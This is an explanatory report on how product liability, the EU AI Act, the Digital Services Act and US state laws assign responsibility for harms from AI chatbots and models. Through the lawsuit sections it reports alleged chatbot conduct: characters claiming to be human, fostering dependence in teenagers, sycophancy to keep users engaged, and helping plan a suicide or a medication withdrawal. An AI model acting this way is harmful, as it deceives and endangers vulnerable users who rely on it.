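The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2014 safety standards prohibit adding radioactive material to food or cosmetics, as well as its "frivolous" use in toys and jewellery. They also normally rule out X-raying people for art or publicity. Other consumer products can be allowed. Many household smoke detectors, for example, contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium, which regulators accept because the dose is very small and the detectors save lives. That decision is based on the detector's use in the home,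 not on the benefits of radiation in cancer treatment.

Medicine doesn't get a blanket exemption either. The Commission assumes that radiation does more good than harm in medicine as a whole, but still expects doctors to justify each type of procedure and then its use on the individual patient. Even when a scan could save a life, they have to keep the dose no higher than the purpose requires.

It is easy to call a glowing toy "frivolous", but a companion chatbot may be an idle amusement for one user and the only company another has all week. A government that decided which conversations were worthwhile would also be interfering with speech, which is much more serious than regulating jewellery. Permission in advance works for radiation partly because the equipment is expensive and there are few practices, whereas anyone can start a new use of ChatGPT by typing a sentence. Regulators could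 probably apply the principle to a product, such as a romantic companion for children, but not to every conversation people have with a general assistant.

### Product liability and safer designs

Product liability, by contrast, starts with an injured person who sues. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the basic rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that judges don't have to follow. Under that rule, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes.

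A product can be defective because of its design, even if the factory made it perfectly. Many courts decide this with a risk-utility test, which usually means comparing the product with a safer version that the manufacturer could reasonably have sold. Suppose the safer version would prevent an expected harm of ΔH, at an extra cost of C and with a loss of usefulness of ΔU. Roughly speaking, the original design is defective if

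ΔH > C + ΔU

A power saw without a blade guard would be defective if a guard added $10 to the cost of each saw, slowed some cuts (a loss worth $5) and prevented injuries worth an average of $40 per saw, since $40 is more than $15. The manufacturer couldn't defend the design by saying that its saws have built a million houses, because saws with guards would have built them too. But if the guard made it impossible to cut thick timber, the loss to carpenters would count as lost utility (ΔU), even if the person suing had never cut any.

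Benefits to other users count only if those users would lose them under the safer design. This is much like the moral requirement that a harm be necessary to the benefit.

California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, makes things easier for the injured person. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It also held that once someone shows a design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot company would therefore have to produce evidence of what a safeguard would cost, which it can do much more easily than a grieving family.

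The comparison with a saw is weaker for the model itself. An engineer can show a court a blade guard, but nobody can identify the parameters behind a harmful answer and say exactly what else would change if the company retrained them. It is much easier to propose a safer system, such as one that checks ages or ends certain conversations. Lawyers will probably focus on those features, even when the model's training contributed to the harm.

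### Suppliers of parts and materials

If one company makes the model and another builds the chatbot, the component parts doctrine helps determine whether the model's maker is liable. In the 1980s, a small company, Vitek, used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, some of which broke up inside patients and damaged the bone. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont, and nearly all of them lost. The courts reasoned that Teflon itself was not defective, and that a company selling a material with thousands of uses can't be expected to test every one.

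DuPont had sold a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant but spent millions of dollars defending itself. Other suppliers began refusing to sell materials for implants, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect them. These events support Leicht's fear that liability can make useful products disappear. But they don't support the bundled justification, because DuPont won on the grounds that it didn't control the implants, and would have won even if Teflon's other uses had been worthless.

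A supplier can still be liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and doing so made the product defective. A developer that sells access to a model through an API has more control than DuPont had. DuPont did not handle its Teflon after selling it, but the developer runs the model on its own servers every time someone sends the companion app a message. It can look for signs of trouble and cut off the app's access. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a position more like DuPont's, although it chose to give up that control.

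### The exception for prescription drugs

Of these four bodies of law, the Restatement's special rule for prescription drugs comes closest to a bundled justification, because a drug's benefit to one group of patients protects the manufacturer from design claims by another. A drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Thalidomide clearly meets this standard, because informed doctors prescribe it for myeloma. A woman who took it while pregnant could still sue over an inadequate warning, or sue her doctor, but she couldn't claim that the drug's design was defective.

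A developer of a general-purpose model might welcome a similar rule. Well-informed people would certainly give the model to some class of users, such as mathematicians, so its design would almost never count as defective.

The rule makes sense only because patients can't get the drug without a doctor. The doctor examines them, knows or should know what else they are taking, and can refuse to prescribe the drug or stop the treatment if it goes wrong. If doctors do their job, the drug reaches only the people it helps, so there is little reason to redesign it. ChatGPT has no equivalent of the doctor, so a sixteen-year-old can sign up alone, and the only screening is whatever the product does itself.

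The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Anti-seizure drugs generally require a prescription, but if the allegation is true, she was able to get a plan for stopping them from a chatbot alone.

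Some AI products have gatekeepers. Biologists, for example, apply through programmes for access to less restricted models, and a hospital could offer a therapy chatbot only to patients whose clinicians had recommended it. The drug rule would be easier to defend for such products. Age estimation is a much weaker substitute for a gatekeeper, because it sorts users into two groups and can't detect whether an adult is in crisis.

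A chatbot company would be borrowing a rule that many courts won't apply even to drug companies. The lawyer George Conk argued that drug companies, like other manufacturers, should have to adopt reasonable safer designs. Informed doctors will presumably prescribe a safer drug if one is already on sale, so the disagreement mostly concerns safer drugs that a company could have developed but didn't. Bexis (2011), a blogger on drug and device law, lists courts in Nebraska, Georgia and Pennsylvania, and a federal court applying Florida law, that refused to apply the rule to prescription drugs. Henderson and Twerski, two of the Restatement's drafters, still recommend it in *Drug Design Liability* (2023).

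### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have begun to apply this law to chatbots in lawsuits over deaths. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, started using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters and believed he loved one of them. Some characters insisted that they were real people, and others presented themselves as therapists. The company didn't check users' ages, and app stores rated the app suitable for twelve-year-olds until mid-2024.

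The defendants mainly argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the app was a service, not a product. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the whole case. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the order doesn't show that the app caused the death.

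Conway said only that the court was not yet prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. The defendants had compared that output with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why the words a model strings together express anything. A later court could well disagree.

Conway also held that Character.AI was a product for those of Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for those that arose from ideas or expressions within it. Claims about the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms counted as claims about defects. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), written for lawyers who bring such cases, cites the order as recognising that platforms built on language models are products. That overstates the order, because Conway excluded claims about what the characters said.

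The line between design and expression is easier to draw for a missing age check than for the way a chatbot talks. A character's warmth is a design choice by the company, but the chatbot conveys it entirely in words, so the company can describe almost any complaint about the chatbot's manner as a complaint about expression.

The part of the order about Google matters most for companies that supply models. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on the language model LaMDA, which Google had declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Google had built the model underlying Character.AI and later supplied the specialised chips and cloud computing it needed. Conway said using technology similar to what Google had published would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and took a substantial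 part in integrating its models into the app. This allegation was enough for the claim to continue, as was the allegation that the model's humanlike manner had made the app defective.

So the company behind a model could be liable for harm in someone else's app, at least if it was closely involved. By Garcia's account, Google did much more for Character.AI than a developer does for an ordinary API customer. The order does not settle whether a developer that only sold access could be liable.

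Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before any jury heard it, and also settled four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The 2025 order can still influence other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

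### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework. His parents say that within months he was talking to it for about four hours a day, often about suicide. He died in April 2025. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. According to Advocate Magazine, they argued that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to build intimacy with a child or help him plan his death.

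According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had recorded 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. If that is right, it matters a great deal for the risk-utility test, because a product that can count such messages could presumably also end the conversation or alert someone, and doing so would not make it less useful to chemists. OpenAI had also conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so it will find it hard to argue that the fault was unforeseeable.

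OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Causation may well be the hardest thing for the family to prove. But a sixteen-year-old's breach of the terms of use is a weak defence if the company had good reason to expect teenagers to break them.

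In February 2026 a California judge coordinated Raine with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order put the cases under common management but did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. New suits were still being added to the proceeding in October.

Other cases involve victims who had not asked the chatbot for anything. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling addressed the overlap with cases in state court and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it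 could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have mostly taken another route. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. They also object to its collection of children's data and its use of sycophancy to keep people hooked. A product's benefits are largely irrelevant to a claim of deception, because a company that misled parents about safety still misled them even if its model later cures a disease.

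On the same day, the family of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, filed one of the new private suits. They allege that months of philosophical conversation with the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering. His father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI will help to cure cancer. "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old," he said in a statement released by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family. A company could reply that the chatbot also helps fifteen-year-olds with their homework, and a court could weigh that benefit against the risk to them. The cancer research would be relevant only if protecting fifteen-year-olds made the model less useful for that research.

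## How EU law divides duties between models, systems and services

The European Union has tried to assign responsibility for AI harms in advance, whereas courts consider a death like Adam Raine's only after it has happened. A company that offers one model in the EU to both chemists and teenagers therefore has duties at several levels. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models and, separately, the systems that companies build from them. The Digital Services Act adds duties for services with very large audiences. Hardly any of these rules let a company offset harm in one use with benefits in another.

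### How models came into a law about purposes

Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, a provider's duties depended mainly on the system's intended purpose, much as they do for a blood glucose meter. The current text, reproduced with the July 2026 changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that advertises an app for ranking job applicants therefore can't easily disown that purpose in its terms of use.

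ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and had no specific purpose. Under the original approach, most duties would have fallen on whoever turned its model into a product such as a recruitment tool, often a small company that could not inspect the model's training or correct its faults. Legislators added general-purpose models, which were missing from the first draft, because generative AI was spreading so fast, according to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

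The final AI Act kept the rules about what systems are used for and gained a chapter on general-purpose models, which applies however a company supplies them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways to supply a model. A company that never sells its model separately is normally covered as soon as it builds the model into a chatbot for the public, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

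*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains a model, fine-tunes it and builds it into ChatGPT, while a hospital that subscribes to ChatGPT is only a deployer. A teenager using ChatGPT at home has no duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

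### Duties on the model

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Providers outside the EU must have a representative in the EU. These duties have applied since August 2025. A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free licence is excused from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

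None of this depends on how anyone uses the model. The information for other companies probably helps consumers most, since the developer of a companion app can hardly guard against weaknesses it doesn't know about.

The Act adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to:

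- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties are better suited to the risk of biological weapons than to loneliness. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact because of the models' reach or their effects on, for example, public health. Dependence on chatbots could well affect public health, but it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced models. A companion app doesn't need advanced abilities such as proving theorems, and GPT-3 could already keep lonely people company in the experiments that Tappin describes.

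The duty to report incidents may reach further. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to, which could cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. A company that denies any causal connection, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, would presumably also deny that it had a serious incident to report.

### Whether benefits can make a systemic risk acceptable

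The Act doesn't specify how much systemic risk is too much. The main guidance is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they meet their legal duties, while those that don't have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company commits to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judging the model against them, and deciding on that basis whether to continue developing or supplying it. The commitment mentions only risks, not benefits. The Act's definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, doesn't include benefits either.

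CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to define measurable levels of risk in advance, based on what the model can do. They are supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. So a company that discovers its model would help someone make a biological weapon can't use the model's skill at designing vaccines as a reason to raise its risk limit at the last minute.

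However, CSET also points out that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. The Code has no formula for subtracting benefits from risks, but a company that expects its model to cure diseases could set a high limit from the start. Under the Code, any weighing of benefits against risks would happen inside the company, whereas the EPA weighs a chemical's benefits openly.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation on a large scale. Only the last resembles the consumer harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, but a chatbot can harm one teenager without manipulating people on a large scale.

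### Bans, high-risk uses and transparency

The Act's other rules apply to systems. Two of its bans could apply to a companion chatbot. One prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the other prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is enough that the system has this effect, even if the provider didn't intend it.

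These conditions are hard to meet. Few lawyers would call the reluctance to apologise seen in the flattery experiments significant harm. The case would be stronger against a company whose chatbot discouraged a suicidal fifteen-year-old from asking for help, though proving what the chatbot caused could be as difficult as it is in American courts. Neither ban exempts a system because its underlying model is valuable elsewhere.

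A newer ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, is a good example of separating a harmful use from a useful model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, prohibits systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

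The Omnibus explains that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, but they may not supply a system that puts this ability to abusive use without trying to prevent the abuse. It suggests safeguards that change the model, including cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters and usage restrictions that leave the model unchanged. The provider can choose any combination that works. This is close to the safer-design test in product liability, and a provider can't pass it by showing that the same model helps radiologists.

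High-risk systems are legal but carry the most requirements. One group is made up of listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The other is AI that is itself a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Providers have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make sure the system is accurate and secure.

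The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companion chatbots or general assistants, but it does include systems that recognise emotions. The Act counts a system as recognising emotions only if it uses biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. Inferring sadness from the tone of a user's voice could therefore make a companion chatbot high-risk, but inferring it from a typed message saying "I want to die" would not.

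The main rule written with chatbots in mind requires transparency. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Providers also have to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that computers can detect it. The disclosure rule addresses Megan Garcia's allegation that some of Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people. But people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and disclosure doesn't make the chatbot less flattering.

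The AI Act also leaves other consumer and product safety law in place. For instance, the EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, so a European court should be able to settle quickly whether a chatbot app is a product, the question Character.AI raised in Florida.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A general-purpose system may have no high-risk use at first and gain one later. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that companies have to anticipate when a change will bring new duties. Article 25 determines who has those duties.

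Suppose a recruitment firm gives a general assistant new instructions and uses it to rank job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of the high-risk system. The firm would have to carry out the risk management, documentation and assessment that the Act requires, even if it had never trained a model. The company that supplied the assistant would no longer be the provider of that system.

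This is partly fair, because the recruitment firm chose the new purpose. The Shanghai court reasoned similarly in considering what AlienChat's developers had done to another company's model. But the recruitment firm may not know why the assistant ranks one applicant above another. The original provider must therefore give the firm documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide technical access for testing.

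However, the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider could put this in its terms and leave the recruitment firm to comply without its help. The firm would still have some protection, because the model's provider must give basic information to everyone who builds on the model. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what help it will give. If the supplier refuses to sign, the firm can't comply and should choose another model.

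The law is less clear when a manager pastes job applications into ChatGPT. The provider defines the intended purpose, so the manager has arguably used the system contrary to that purpose without changing it. The opposite reading would make the manager's employer a provider because of a single afternoon's use. A company that sets up a permanent tool for ranking applicants would have a much weaker argument that it hasn't changed the system's purpose.

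Article 25 would have had little effect on AlienChat itself. In the EU, the app's developers would already count as providers of their own system, and changing the system prompt to create a companion app wouldn't bring high-risk duties because a companion app is not a high-risk use.

### Whether a model for scientists and consumers is exempt

The Act doesn't apply to systems or models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. A developer that also sells its model to consumers almost certainly can't use this exemption, even if the model serves many scientists.

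*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption covers only AI that is both developed and used exclusively for research. A general-purpose model trained to write code, answer medical questions and plan holidays fails the development condition, and selling it to the public fails the use condition. The Act's recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that any other system remains subject to the Act even when people use it for research, so ChatGPT is still covered when scientists use it.

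Offering scientists a separate product doesn't solve the problem either. Claude Science runs on Claude models that are already on general sale. Claude Mythos goes only to vetted organisations, but it shares a model with Claude Fable and also serves cybersecurity teams. GPT-Rosalind is a harder case, since OpenAI fine-tuned it for the life sciences and restricts who can use it. The fine-tuned version might qualify for the research exemption, depending on whether a drug company's commercial work counts as scientific research, but any general model it was built from would not. The best candidates are specialised models such as Evo 2, as long as their developers made them, and supply them, only for research.

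Another exemption covers research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 97, the developer must comply with the Act once it places the model on the market. So the exemption covers a company's laboratory experiments with a new model, but ends when the company puts the model in a chatbot.

The line between research and deployment is debatable. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes how developers might run a "simulation" on live data, or split a model across several systems so that each looks like research. Regulators will need to look at what a company does with the results as well as what it calls the project.

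Losing the exemption adds few duties for most scientists. A chemist who uses a general-purpose model to analyse data is not using a high-risk system, and almost all the model-level duties fall on the developer. The university must still help its staff learn to use AI sensibly. Biologists could be affected more, because a developer may filter questions about viruses to reduce biological risk, and the Act gives virologists no right to an unfiltered version.

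### One supervisor for the model and its maker's chatbot

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also changed who enforces these rules. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Commission already had exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office also has exclusive power over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose general-purpose model was developed by the same company or group of companies. If a training fault makes ChatGPT flatter its users, one authority can examine both the model and the product. This partly solves the problem of dividing products among sectoral regulators.

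National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company makes both the model and the system. These are AI in products with their own safety law, such as medical devices; AI for critical infrastructure; AI for the administration of justice; and some systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The aim is to leave supervision to specialists where they exist. The AI Office also has no power over an outside company that only uses the system, so a hospital that subscribes to ChatGPT still answers to its national authority.

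Which authority supervises a companion app depends on whether the app's provider also developed the model. If OpenAI offered a companion based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a small company in Lisbon built an identical companion through OpenAI's API, a Portuguese authority would normally supervise the app while the AI Office supervised the model, even though the risk to lonely users would be the same. A national authority that suspects a problem in a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must answer within four months, which is too slow for an urgent problem such as a risk of suicide among teenagers.

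The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order a system off the market, but it may not have enough staff to do so. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give it adequate resources, including permanent staff with technical expertise, though it leaves the number of staff to the budget.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the December 2027 date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

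It is easy to tell whether someone has modified a machine that normally stays the same for ten years, but harder with a product whose general-purpose model may be replaced every few months. Under the Omnibus, a significant change to the system's design ends the grace period, but a company could argue that a new model is only a replacement component. If regulators accepted that argument, old recruitment tools could keep their exemption even after every component had been replaced.

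### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Whether a service meets this threshold depends on its type and the size of its audience, not on training compute or a declared purpose.

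ChatGPT had passed the threshold some time before, but people disagreed about whether an AI assistant could be a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT couldn't do that at launch, but it can now. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it also answers many questions without looking anything up.

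OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks every year, and again before it introduces features that could critically affect them. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) lists the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being among the subjects these assessments must cover. The company also has to reduce the risks it finds, pay for independent audits and publish a record of its advertising. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline, while the other sources give January 2027.

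This EU rule best fits many of the consumer harms in the lawsuits. It explicitly covers mental well-being, and it addresses effects across a huge audience even if no single conversation breaks the law. Regulators can also apply it without deciding whether loneliness is "specific" to advanced models.

The Commission has not settled whether the designation covers the conversations that matter most. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT about feeling worthless may never cause it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. They argue that ChatGPT's chat function could still count as a system "related" to the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess the chat function's risks. That seems sensible, since the same model answers in both cases and users can hardly tell when ChatGPT switches between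 them.

Vetted outside researchers will also be able to ask OpenAI for data to study systemic risks, subject to protections for confidentiality and trade secrets. The best trials of chatbots and loneliness have lasted weeks, so records of how people's use changes over a year could be very valuable, although these records wouldn't show what those people would have done without ChatGPT.

The designation gives the AI Office a second reason to supervise ChatGPT, because the Omnibus put AI systems that are very large search engines under its authority. The Omnibus treats the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act as the starting point, so that companies don't have to do the same work twice. But it lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so an official who learned about ChatGPT's effect on minors under one law might have to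 request the same information again under the other.

Size is also a crude measure of risk. An app with two million users, most of them isolated teenagers, could do more harm per person than ChatGPT and remain far below the threshold. It would still have to obey the AI Act's bans and tell users that it was AI, but it would be exempt from the yearly assessment of users' mental well-being.

### One model in three products

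Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to build a data analysis tool for laboratories and a chatbot that 100 million Europeans use to search the web. A separate company uses the model through the API in an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes.

| Duty | Laboratory tool | Consumer chatbot | Insulin app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, safety testing and incident reports for the model | Model's developer | Model's developer | Model's developer |
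| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, if users interact with it |
| High-risk duties under the AI Act | No | Normally no | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Medical device law | No | Not without a medical purpose | Yes |
| Strictest duties under the Digital Services Act | No | Yes, if designated | No |
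| Supervisor of the system | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |

The developer has to test the model for systemic risks once for all three products. This makes sense for an ability such as designing a virus, which the model might have in any of the products. The developer's tests would not show whether the app recommends a safe dose of insulin, but medical device law requires the app's maker to show that.

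Medical device law does consider benefits. The app's maker can argue that better control of blood sugar justifies a small risk of error, because the same patients receive the benefit and bear the risk. The maker can't count as a benefit the discoveries that chemists make with the laboratory tool built on the same model.

The consumer chatbot's legal status is the least settled. If its provider advertised it for choosing insulin doses, it would have a medical purpose and be subject to the corresponding rules. If people only ask it about insulin, it probably remains a general assistant. The provider of the specialised app would have to prove that the app's advice was safe, while the chatbot could give the same advice to many more people without any medical assessment. Requiring medical approval for every assistant that can discuss diabetes would close this gap, but it would also remove a source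 of information that some patients cannot replace.

### Is compute a poor measure of risk?

The heaviest duties attached to the model depend on how much computation was used to train it, regardless of which of the three products it is in. Critics call this a poor measure of risk because a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less computation. If, for illustration, methods became twice as efficient every year, an ability that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10²⁴ in three years. That is well below the threshold, but the ability would be just as dangerous.

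The threshold can also cover too many models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, an older model may fall far behind them and still be above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would still have to test for risks that newer models had already made much worse.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risks. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that the argument has to be based on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users and the tools it can work with. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend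 the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

Compute also remains useful as a first filter, since a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The threshold then determines which companies must test whether their models are dangerous. This is a reasonable use of a rough measure, provided the Commission also designates efficient models that fall below the threshold, without waiting for an accident.

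This reply works well for weapons and hacking, where more capable models are generally more dangerous, but much less well for consumer harms. A small model with a seductive system prompt and no age check could harm a fifteen-year-old more than the largest model in a well-designed homework tool. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would bring more models under the Act's systemic-risk duties, but it wouldn't require companion apps to check users' ages.

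## Rules that apply to the model or its developer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the most advanced AI models. The laws are very similar and are meant to prevent disasters such as an engineered pandemic. They apply to a developer whether its model is used in a laboratory tool or a companion app, but they cover almost none of the harms a chatbot could do to a single user.

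### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The laws grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant certain events causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer broke these rules and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

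Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that large models would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks, while smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous would have been exempt.

People make much the same argument for regulating deployments. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 requires much less of the developers above the threshold, who mainly have to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

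New York's RAISE Act also became narrower. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had already agreed on changes, and the amended version closely follows California's law. Illinois then copied most of that text into SB 315, which passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois's governor signed it in July 2026.

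### What developers have to do

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 500 billion parameters would exceed this threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

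Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model and sells it as a companion probably does not qualify.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report serious incidents.

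| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
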